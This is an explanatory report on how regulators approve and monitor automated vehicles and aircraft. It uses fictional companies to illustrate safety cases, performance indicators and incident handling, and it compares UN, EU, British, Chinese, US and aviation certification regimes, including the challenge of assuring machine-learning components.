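# Safety thresholds, audits and in-service monitoring for automated vehicles and aircraft

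## Automated vehicles and aircraft, and the checks made over their working life

An automated vehicle or aircraft does some or all of the work of a human driver or pilot. Regulators have to judge whether it is safe enough before they allow it into public use, then check that judgement once it is in service. Aviation authorities have done both for decades, with numerical accident targets and routine surveillance of airlines. Road authorities are now building their equivalent, around services that are already large. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened driverless rides in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

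### The machines

For road vehicles, this section covers the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driving or supervising while it is active. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for these systems, defines the driving task to include actions that take milliseconds, such as braking or steering to stay in lane, and those that take seconds, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap, but not choosing the destination. The section includes both cars and trucks, whether they travel within a defined area or between two fixed hubs, but excludes driver-assistance features, which need a person to watch the road.

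In crewed aircraft, automation handles particular functions while trained pilots watch the instruments. An autopilot holds height and heading, for example, and an automatic landing system can land the aircraft in fog. Drones flown beyond the remote pilot's sight are a harder case because the pilot cannot look out for other traffic and must rely on sensors, a radio link and rules about who may use the airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight, has adopted standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders. It calls them the basic building blocks of a framework, which suggests that much of the framework is still to be written.

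### One service, from design to incident

Suppose a manufacturer, Corrie, builds a driverless car, and an operator, Tern, plans to run 200 of them as robotaxis in a mid-sized city. Both companies and all their figures are fictional.

Corrie starts with the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it designs the system. For Tern's city it chooses mapped central streets with limits up to 40 mph, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the vehicle must operate safely within the ODD, detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. If snow starts to fall, a Tern car has to detect it and stop somewhere safe, since nobody aboard can take over. Corrie can remove a street from the ODD if it cannot show that the car is safe there.

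Inside the ODD, Corrie's engineers look for hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines a hazard in *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015) as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. This definition also works for road vehicles. For example, a stopped bus is a hazard for Tern's fleet because it hides people who cross in front of it. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, from a bruise to a death, and probability is how likely that outcome is. The FAA defines risk as the combination of severity and probability. Exposure is the number of miles, hours, trips or encounters over which events can happen. If someone steps out from behind a bus once in every 10,000 miles, and Tern's fleet drives 10 million miles a year, the fleet encounters 1,000 such people a year.

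*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to combine these quantities by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and by its consequences, then adding up the products across the whole ODD. Corrie's simulations give one crash in 5,000 bus encounters, and Corrie assumes that one such crash in ten causes a serious injury. With 1,000 encounters a year, the product is 1,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/10 = 0.02 serious injuries a year, or one in fifty years, which Corrie must add to the products for several hundred other scenarios.

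All this goes into the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Corrie claims, for example, that the car avoids people who emerge from behind buses. The evidence is 50,000 simulated encounters and 300 on a test track with a moving dummy, and the argument is that performance in those tests predicts performance on the street. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) also requires the company to record "defeaters", counterarguments that it must either answer or openly accept as residual risk. Corrie records that its simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway, but it judges that real pedestrians rarely do and accepts the risk.

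Corrie now submits the safety case to the approval authority. This is the sequence under type approval, where an authority approves the design before sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that it complies and the regulator checks afterwards. An auditor, from the authority or from a technical service working for it, examines the test methods and Corrie's safety management system (SMS), which is its processes for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and learning from events. The SMS includes a confidential channel through which any engineer can report a hazard, and a named executive who controls the budget and answers for the result. The FAA requires the airlines and aircraft makers it regulates to have both. The auditor sends its findings to the authority, Corrie makes the required corrections, and the authority issues a certificate.

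Tern takes over the work at launch. The European Commission's rules leave member states free to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so in Europe Tern may need a separate permit from a national or local body. Tern's remote staff may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary, or request a safe stop, but under the 2022 text they may not drive. Tern sends driving logs to Corrie every night, and Corrie sends periodic reports to the authority. The Commission uses "in-service monitoring" for the data that the manufacturer gathers, from its own vehicles and elsewhere, and "in-service reporting" for the data that it passes on. Unless the rules fix the contents of the reports, an authority that receives only the reports depends on what the manufacturer chooses to include.

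The logs supply data for a set of safety performance indicators (SPIs). ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), applicable since 26 November 2026, defines an SPI as a metric for measuring and monitoring safety performance, including progress towards a safety objective. For automated vehicles, it is more useful to define an SPI narrowly, as a measured quantity with a limit, chosen so that crossing the limit casts doubt on a claim in the safety case. Corrie counts how often a car brakes hard within two metres of a pedestrian and sets the limit at three times per 100,000 miles. Hard braking is a leading indicator because it counts precursors of harm, while injuries per million miles is a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has occurred. ICAO defines these terms differently. According to World Fuel Services' *ICAO Safety Performance Indicators*, frequent low-severity outcomes are "precursor"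 indicators within the lagging group, and leading indicators measure an organisation's processes and inputs, such as the share of remote staff at Tern with up-to-date training.

Every rate also needs the right measure of exposure as its denominator. Hubbard's California figures show that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles with no passenger. Suppose the same holds for Tern, and that four passengers are injured in a year in which its cars drive 10 million miles. That is 0.4 injuries per million miles driven, but about 0.8 per million miles with a passenger aboard, and only the second rate measures a passenger's risk. The rate for pedestrian injuries should include all miles, because an empty car can also hit a pedestrian.

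Eight months after launch, Corrie rewrites the software that predicts where pedestrians will walk. It repeats the simulations and track tests, revises the safety case, and gives the new version its own software identification number, which EU rules use to tie a certificate to particular software. The authority receives the file and decides whether the approval still covers the car. Tern receives the release with notes for its remote staff. Over the next two weeks, the fleet records 15 hard-braking events near pedestrians, compared with about 8 expected at the old rate. The new rate is four per 100,000 miles, which is over the limit. Tern's staff notice cars stopping late beside buses, but nobody has told them who to report it to.

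Then a man steps out from behind a bus and turns back, and a Tern car knocks him down and breaks his wrist. Tern takes the car out of service and preserves the recording from its on-board data storage. The regulator receives an incident report. In the United States the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has asked for a three-year extension of its programme for collecting such reports (NHTSA, 2026). If the case is serious enough, an independent crash investigator, in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board, takes the recording, the software version and the safety case, and publishes a finding on the cause with recommendations. Only the regulator can order a recall. Corrie meanwhile runs its own inquiry, finds the defeater it had accepted a year earlier, and sends the regulator a proposed remedy.

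Corrie had recorded the weakness and Tern's staff had seen its effects, but neither connected the two. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) treats interfaces between organisations as a source of risk in their own right and recommends formal agreements on who monitors what. The FAA requires a company that finds a hazard in the operating environment to notify any partner that could address it.

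### Why approval before launch cannot settle the matter

The authority in this story did nothing wrong. It approved a car on good evidence, and the evidence went out of date.

Part of the difficulty is that severe events are rare. In a million miles of road testing, a car would encounter people behind buses about 100 times. Even if the car were five times more dangerous than Corrie's estimate, it would have about a 90% chance of hitting none of them.

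The vehicles' surroundings also change. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was adding this coverage across five US areas within a week in October 2026. New areas have different bus stops, schools and driving habits. Even within a fixed area, roadworks and new kinds of scooter change what the cars encounter.

The vehicles also change. Manufacturers update cars' software over the air and change the hardware too. In August 2026, Waymo opened rides in a new vehicle, the Ojai van, to all its customers in three cities, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). Such changes mean that some of the earlier evidence concerns a different system from the one now on the road, though they do not necessarily make a service more dangerous.

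The deepest problem is that the risk estimate rests on assumptions that nobody can check fully in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that the operating domain is too large to test exhaustively and that the causal routes to a hazard in AI systems are often indirect. Simulation covers more ground, but Op den Camp and de Gelder note that validating the simulation models is itself a challenge. And because the terms in the risk estimate multiply, modest errors compound. Suppose that Tern expands into districts where people step out from behind buses once in 2,000 miles, and that the update raises the chance of a crash in each encounter to one in 1,000:

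| Situation | Encounters a year | Chance of a crash in each | Crashes a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| New districts | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Faulty update | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

Together the two changes raise the rate of serious injuries from one in fifty years to one every two years. Encounter counts would reveal the first change within weeks, and hard-braking counts might reveal the second. Both would probably show up before anyone was badly hurt.

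More testing before launch helps catch gross failures, but it cannot supply data on streets the fleet has not entered or software that nobody has written. The public therefore takes part in the last stage of the test. This is easier to defend if the first fleet is small, the limits on the indicators are set before launch, and someone has the authority to stop the service when it crosses them.

Governments have largely accepted the argument for monitoring automated vehicles after deployment. The draft global regulation that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026 covers such monitoring as well as the safety management system (SMS), the test environment and the safety case (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The UN's vehicle forum approved its rules that June, and they require manufacturers to have an audited SMS covering the system's full life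 cycle (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries that use type approval is not yet in force. The UN will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

### Where road and air differ

Many of these methods come from aviation and only partly apply to cars. An airliner has certified components, licensed crews fly it between controlled airports, and most of the aircraft around it also have trained pilots. A robotaxi shares the street with children, cyclists and badly parked vans, and its manufacturer cannot train or certify other road users. An aviation analyst can therefore list the encounters that matter with more confidence than Corrie can, and an airliner's pilots may recover from a fault that the analyst missed. Tern's cars have no driver to do this.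 They can only make a safe stop or rely on a remote operator, who is not allowed to drive them.

Changes to safety-critical aircraft software are also rare and go through certification, so airlines can pool data from years of flying on essentially the same system. A car maker may release several versions in a year. Each release raises the question of how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence, which the aviation industry has little experience answering.

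One airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while road deaths come mostly in ones and twos, spread over an enormous number of miles. An airline may go decades without a fatal accident, so its safety staff learn mainly from precursors to accidents. A large robotaxi fleet will have minor collisions often enough for its operator to measure their rate, but too few deaths to show much about the safety of any single software version.

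Drones share features of both automated vehicles and conventional aircraft. A remote pilot flies them in regulated airspace with nobody aboard, so the people at risk are those on the ground and in other aircraft. ICAO's amendment now requires states to mandate a safety management system (SMS) for certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, and for the maintenance organisations that serve them.

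## Which rules apply to automated road vehicles

Corrie's car needs different permissions depending on where Tern runs it. In France, an approval authority must certify the driving system before Corrie can sell the car. In California, Corrie itself certifies the car, and the companies then need permission from one state agency to run it without a driver and from another to carry paying passengers. In Britain, Parliament has passed an Act for such cars, but ministers have not yet decided how a company applies under it.

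The rules for an automated vehicle depend first on where it will drive, then on how much the system relies on a person. Driver-assistance systems come under other rules, and the new UN framework excludes them, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. Some regimes have a separate regulation for cars that drive themselves but need a person aboard to take over on request. The rules also depend on the vehicle's category (car, bus or truck) and its service, because carrying paying passengers often requires its own permit.

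The status of each document is also worth checking. A text may be binding, adopted but not yet in force, voluntary, or only proposed, and news reports often don't make clear which.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, Corrie gives an authority a file and a sample vehicle. The authority runs or watches tests and certifies the type. Corrie may then build thousands of copies, declaring that each one matches the certified type. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, Corrie can start selling once it declares that its vehicles comply. The regulator tests cars already on the market and investigates when complaints or crashes suggest a fault.

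Self-certification works well when a company and a regulator can apply the same standard separately and get the same answer. US law therefore requires the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Such standards are suited to measuring the stopping distance of brakes but not to judging whether a car gives a cyclist enough room, and no FMVSS yet covers how an automated system drives. When Corrie certifies its car in the United States, it confirms that the brakes, lamps and airbags meet the standards but does not have to certify how the car drives.

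An approval authority can work with looser requirements, because an official judges the evidence before the car is sold. The official may lack the expertise to do this well, or may rely too much on what the manufacturer chose to show. Under the UN system, other countries then accept the certificate, so a weak authority can affect road safety in those countries too.

### Two treaties and two UN texts

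The UN rules rest on two treaties. The 1958 Agreement is built around type approval. Its parties write common UN Regulations, and a party that applies one accepts the certificates that other parties issue under it. The 1998 Agreement has no such mutual recognition. It lets countries with different systems, including the United States, agree on technical content through Global Technical Regulations (GTRs). Each country then decides through its own legal process how much to adopt, and Sidley notes that it may keep or adopt stricter rules. Australia does not fit this division neatly, because it belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. Its representative pointed this out in a session recorded in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents.

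On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. R185 covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The two texts require much the same things. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 that both rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). A conventional braking rule sets a speed and a stopping distance, which an engineer can measure. The GTR has requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and Sidley points out that it sets no objective, quantitative ones. Track and road tests remain, mainly to check the manufacturer's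 argument. Two competent authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same file.

R185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice in July 2026 opened a six-month objection period, which runs until about 30 January 2027. Accounts that date R185 from July 2026 repeat a mistake in a June UN News report, which said the rules would probably take effect in about a month. More than a fifth of the parties must object to stop R185, which would mean 13 objections if there were 60 parties. If it passes, it enters into force on the day of its adoption, according to the notice. Even then, a party does not have to apply R185 if it objected or gave notice that it would not start applying the regulation on that date.

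New UN Regulations that WP.29 adopted in March 2026 were expected to take effect on 20 October, seven months later (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026)), so a gap of only one month was never likely. GTR 26 has no comparable objection period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

Even when R185 is in force, Corrie will need more than an R185 certificate, because the car also needs approvals for brakes, steering, lighting, cyber security and software updates. Many of those older regulations were written for vehicles with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that expert groups reviewed the regulations and, by June 2026, had submitted 92 amendment proposals across 88 regulations. The groups also concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own vehicle categories.

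#### The guidance and the second phase

Because the requirements leave so much to judgement, the same experts have written a guidance and interpretation document for both texts. The version of 13 November 2026 went to WP.29's session that month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document is meant to guide companies on evidence and harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. The May draft offered explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). In practice, an authority will probably treat the examples as the normal way to comply, so Corrie would be wise to explain any departure from them. WP.29 expects to vote on the document in March 2027. Some countries had wanted to finish it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations (GlobalAutoRegs).

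A second phase of work began in September 2026, when the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted new terms of reference. The working party also set up workshops, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, where authorities and companies can compare how they apply the rules. The first workshop met on 15 October. The drafting group planned its first session of the new phase for December in The Hague.

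The papers before the group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, show where the first texts are thin:

- **End-to-end systems.** Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. Japan has asked whether the rules need specific requirements for them, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a decision or find the root cause of a crash.
- **Remote support.** Britain has sorted the terms in use into four groups: disabling the system remotely, managing a fleet, giving the system information, and driving the car remotely. It has also suggested possible requirements for what the car must do when expected help does not arrive. Tern's remote staff would fall mostly in the second and third groups.
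- **Handing back control.** Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council want a car that is returning control to a person to withdraw gradually, and to be able to take over again if that person is not controlling it safely.
- **Monitoring and the SMS.** The European Commission has proposed changes to both parts of the text, and to the guidance.

A UN paper on AI in vehicles takes the position that regulated safety systems do not learn on the road, and that retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and release through a controlled update (GlobalAutoRegs). Corrie's new pedestrian software would clearly count as a new version.

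Several cross-references in Annex 6 of GTR 26 point to the wrong paragraphs. The correction goes to the working party in January 2027.

### The European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426 predates R185. It has been in force since 2022 and lets a manufacturer apply to a member state's approval authority for approval of a fully automated vehicle's driving system. It covers defined-area services, hub-to-hub services and automated valet parking, where the car parks itself. Cars that may hand control back to a driver while moving fall under a separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

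The authority, helped by a technical service, assesses Corrie's file. It must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, and it may not approve the car on simulation alone. Corrie also needs an SMS certificate, which lasts at most three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that Corrie does not immediately address. If Corrie loses this certificate, it can also lose the vehicle approval. The authority that granted the approval shares Corrie's periodic reports with the other authorities and the European Commission.

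An approval in one member state does not prove that the car can follow the traffic rules of another. The certificate therefore lists the member states and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules. Corrie would need to extend that list before Tern moved from Lyon to Turin.

The largest practical limit is that the exemptions behind these approvals apply only while registrations of a vehicle type stay at or below 1,500 a year across the EU. Tern's 200 cars are well below that cap, but adding 200 cars in each of eight cities in one year would exceed it, with 1,600 registrations. In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt requirements by July 2024 for approving fully automated vehicles in unlimited numbers, but by mid-2026 it had done so only for valet parking.

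The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, set the technical requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), in force since 22 June, added valet parking to the list of uses allowed unlimited production. Valet parking is a sensible first step because a slow car in a garage can usually just stop if something goes wrong. Robotaxis are still subject to the production cap.

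Another change in the March amendment matters more to Corrie and Tern. The 2022 text required the manufacturer to make safety arrangements with its suppliers. The new wording extends this to any organisation involved in deploying the system, including service providers (European Commission). Tern's staff had noticed cars stopping late beside buses and had nobody to tell. Under the amended rule, Corrie should have had an arrangement with Tern before launch, though the text does not specify what form it must take.

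The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little to these rules. Most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicle approval or civil aviation. Instead, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those sectors. Type approval therefore governs Corrie's pedestrian-prediction software. If Tern used AI to sort job applicants for its remote team, however, the Act would apply directly to that software.

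### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a second decision after type approval. First, an approval authority such as the Vehicle Certification Agency checks the vehicle against technical standards, which will include R185 if that regulation passes. Then the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise it as self-driving. The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. In Tern's city this would most likely be Corrie. A service with nobody aboard who could take over also needs a licensed operator, which would be Tern.

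After launch, an in-use regulator can demand safety data from companies. If they fall short, it can issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. Each year the Secretary of State must also assess how the whole self-driving fleet has performed, including how far that performance is consistent with a published statement of safety principles. No other regime here has a duty quite like this. The fleet-wide assessment is useful because it can show a pattern across several companies that none of them would see in its own data.

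Much of this framework is not yet operating. In June 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027. A year later it was still consulting on the draft safety principles and had yet to consult on the details of authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft principles do not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which the department intends to address elsewhere in the framework.

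In the meantime, companies can run commercial pilots under a vehicle special order, which exempts vehicles that do not meet the normal construction rules. To judge these applications, two government agencies have adapted the method examiners use in human driving tests, and the department expects to use the adapted method for authorisation later (*Automated vehicles*). A pilot might therefore give Corrie evidence for its eventual application and Tern some early revenue.

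### China

China published its mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, five weeks after WP.29 adopted the GTR. China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions to suit China's system (GlobalAutoRegs).

The standard applies to cars, buses and trucks at two levels of automation. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when it asks. At Level 4 the system needs no such person within its operating conditions. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to respond, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must also keep its automated mode off until someone restarts the powertrain (GlobalAutoRegs). These requirements are more prescriptive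 than the passages Sidley quotes from the GTR, and a test engineer could check most of them quickly.

The standard takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types on 1 July 2028. If Corrie obtained approval for a type in May 2027, it could sell that car under the older rules until July 2028. A type first submitted for approval in August 2027 would have to comply from the start. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicles may enter the market, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles recalls.

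### The United States

Federal law governs the vehicle, while the states largely govern who may operate it and where. Corrie certifies that its car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). It does not need federal approval for the driving system. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for cars that have them.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, influences automated driving mostly through its power over defects. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, it can demand documents, investigate, and order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). A car that keeps driving past stopped school buses breaches no FMVSS, but NHTSA can still treat the fault as a safety defect. This power is strong, but NHTSA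 can use it only after finding a problem. Crash reports and other field data are therefore more important in the United States than in a country where an official has already examined the safety case.

Adopting the GTR would bring some of that examination forward, but Sidley judges that the United States "almost certainly will not" write it into federal regulations. The GTR's safety-case approach fits awkwardly with the demand for specific and objective standards. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments until 31 July 2027, unless it extends the period. Its fifteen possible chapters include the SMS, the safety case, remote assistance, work zones and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA plans to publish drafts one by one before combining them (GlobalAutoRegs). The list overlaps heavily with the GTR. A company that ignores the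 finished guidance will break no federal rule, but it may struggle to justify that choice after a serious crash.

In January 2025 NHTSA also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme. Companies that joined would accept independent assessment of their safety processes and give the agency more data, and some would gain a new route to exemptions. The proposal creates no rights or duties, and companies can check the Federal Register for a final rule before planning around the programme.

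In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework (Sidley). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

For now, the states make the decision that most resembles an approval, and their requirements differ widely. California's are among the most developed. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for public deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may carry passengers and charge fares. Both agencies collect data from permit holders and can suspend permits.

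Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has also allowed California police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they had no driver to ticket. In April 2025, the DMV proposed a wider rewrite of its testing and deployment rules, partly to allow trucks over 10,000 pounds, which the earlier rules excluded. Applicants need the current text of Articles 3.7 and 3.8 in Title 13 of the state's regulations, because older guides describe the rules before the rewrite.

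### The regimes side by side

In the table, "auditor" means whoever outside the company examines its safety case or processes.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Approver | Auditor | Monitor in service | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185: objection period runs to about 30 January 2027 | Approval authority where the manufacturer applies | That authority or its technical service | Manufacturer, which reports to the authority | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
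| UN GTR 26: adopted, binding only through national law | Each country decides | Each country decides | Manufacturer, which reports to the national authority | Each country decides |
| EU 2022/1426: in force | Approval authority of a member state | That authority or its technical service | Manufacturer, which reports to the authorities and the Commission | Withdrawal of the SMS certificate and then the approval |
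| Britain's 2024 Act: full operation due in the second half of 2027 | Approval authority for the type, Secretary of State for authorisation | Approval authority, with authorisation details to follow | In-use regulator; Secretary of State assesses the fleet each year | Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation, compliance notices, fines |
| China's GB 44721: new types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Test bodies that the ministry designates | The ministry and the market regulator | Refusal of market entry, recall |
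| US federal law: in force, with no standard for automated driving | None; the manufacturer certifies | None | NHTSA, through crash reports and defect investigations | Recall order, civil penalties |
| California permits: in force | DMV for driverless operation, CPUC for passenger service | DMV staff, when they review an application | DMV and CPUC | Suspension or loss of permits, police notices |

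## Which rules apply to automated aircraft functions and drones

Aviation authorities approve the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, each aircraft that leaves the factory, and the company that flies it. They usually approve an automated function as part of the aircraft's design. Most drones go through a separate approval process, in which the authority examines the planned flight as closely as the drone itself.

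Suppose a manufacturer called Fulmar develops a nine-seat aircraft with a camera that finds the runway and helps the pilot line up with it. The images are interpreted by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. An airline called Skua wants to buy twelve of these aircraft.

### The chain of approvals

Fulmar must first get a type certificate for the design from the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The authority and Fulmar agree which standards apply, and Fulmar then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. The authority checks this work itself or delegates the task. If the standards were written without a feature in mind, the authority can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that design. To fit the camera to existing aircraft, a company would normally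 need a supplemental type certificate.

| Approval | What it covers | Issued in the US by | Issued in the EU by | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | FAA | EASA | Until the holder surrenders it or the authority suspends or revokes it |
| Production approval | The factory's ability to build copies that match the design | FAA | National authority, or EASA in some cases | While the factory keeps to its conditions |
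| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | FAA | Country of registration | While the owner maintains the aircraft properly; the EU adds a yearly review |
| Operator certificate | The airline's crews, maintenance and procedures | FAA | The airline's national authority | While the airline keeps to its conditions |

Fulmar can sell in both the US and the EU without repeating the full certification process. Under a US–EU agreement in force since 2011, the maker's home authority certifies the design and the other authority validates it. For routine changes, the second authority may do little more than accept the first authority's finding. For novel or safety-critical features, it can examine the evidence itself, and it would almost certainly do so for a neural network that helps to land the aircraft. EASA did its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and cleared the redesigned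 aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The agreement does not cover airline certificates, so if Skua is European, it needs separate FAA permission to fly to the United States.

#### Continued airworthiness

The holder of a type certificate has duties that last as long as aircraft of that type fly. Fulmar must publish maintenance instructions, collect and investigate reports of failures, and tell the authority about the serious ones. It must also design a correction if the authority issues an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order to fix an unsafe condition. If Fulmar sells the certificate, the buyer takes over these duties. Boeing's certificate for the 737 dates from 1967, and the company still has to support the aircraft built under it.

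Skua's own duties are to maintain each aircraft, comply with directives and keep records. In the EU, it also needs an approved organisation, in-house or under contract, to manage this work. The rules therefore always assign responsibility for a camera fault, to Fulmar if the fault is in the design and to Skua if its mechanics fitted the wrong part. Corrie and Tern had to settle many of these responsibilities between themselves.

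The details change often, so Skua should check the current text. From 11 January 2027, US owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes and drones can use inspection programmes written by the manufacturer or the owner, according to Comoglio's *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (2026). In Europe, EASA's *Proposed amendments to Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 and associated AMC and GM* (2025) contains 442 pages of proposed changes to the continuing-airworthiness rules and their guidance. The comment period closed on 30 April 2026.

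### Who must have a safety management system

A company with a sound design may still deal badly with the next problem. ICAO's Annex 19 therefore requires states to mandate an SMS for international airlines, the organisations that maintain their aircraft, aircraft designers and manufacturers, air traffic services and certified aerodromes, among others. This SMS has much the same contents as Corrie's, plus staff training.

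The FAA put this duty into Part 5 of its regulations in 2015, at first only for scheduled airlines. A rule in force since 28 May 2024 extended it to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and some manufacturers. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. It covers manufacturers that hold a production certificate and also own the type certificate for the same product or use it under license, and those that license another company to build their design. Existing operators and manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

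Fulmar holds both certificates, so Part 5 applies to it. But if Fulmar buys the camera from a specialist that holds only a supplemental type certificate or a parts approval, Part 5 doesn't require the specialist to run an SMS, even though it trained the network. Fulmar would have to impose that requirement by contract. The EU's rule is broader because it applies to approved design and production organisations generally. Their transition period ended in March 2025.

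### Why machine learning fits software assurance badly

Approval of conventional aircraft software depends on traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard that both authorities accept, engineers break down what the system must do into detailed requirements and write code to meet each one. They trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test, and they measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Where a fault could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

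For example, a warning might sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks the height and the line that checks the wheels, then test each condition separately. If the tests never run another line in the program, either the tests are incomplete or no requirement calls for that line.

Fulmar's network has no such lines to inspect. A short routine multiplies and adds millions of numbers set by training. The engineer can trace the routine to a requirement, but cannot find the numbers responsible for recognising a wet runway at dusk or break "find the runway" down into rules about pixels. Almost every image passes through the whole routine, so a single test can exercise all the code and provide very little evidence about how the network will handle the next image.

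EASA (2026) similarly told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that requirements broken down into ever finer detail may not fully describe a learned system, whose behaviour is inseparable from its data and training. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has consulted on a special condition for machine-learning systems because the certification specifications for small aircraft, the class that includes Fulmar's aircraft, do not adequately cover such systems.

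### EASA's concept paper

EASA is developing its approach in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, covers analysis of the application and its risks, assurance of the AI, human factors, and measures to mitigate the remaining risk. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with a novel issue. Fulmar could therefore have to meet these objectives long before they become law.

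EASA's approach centres on "learning assurance". Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA's process is W-shaped because it adds phases for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it. Engineers then install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Fulmar would have to show that its images represent the conditions in which the camera will work, that the network still performs well on images it has not seen, and that small changes in an image do not cause large changes in the network's output.

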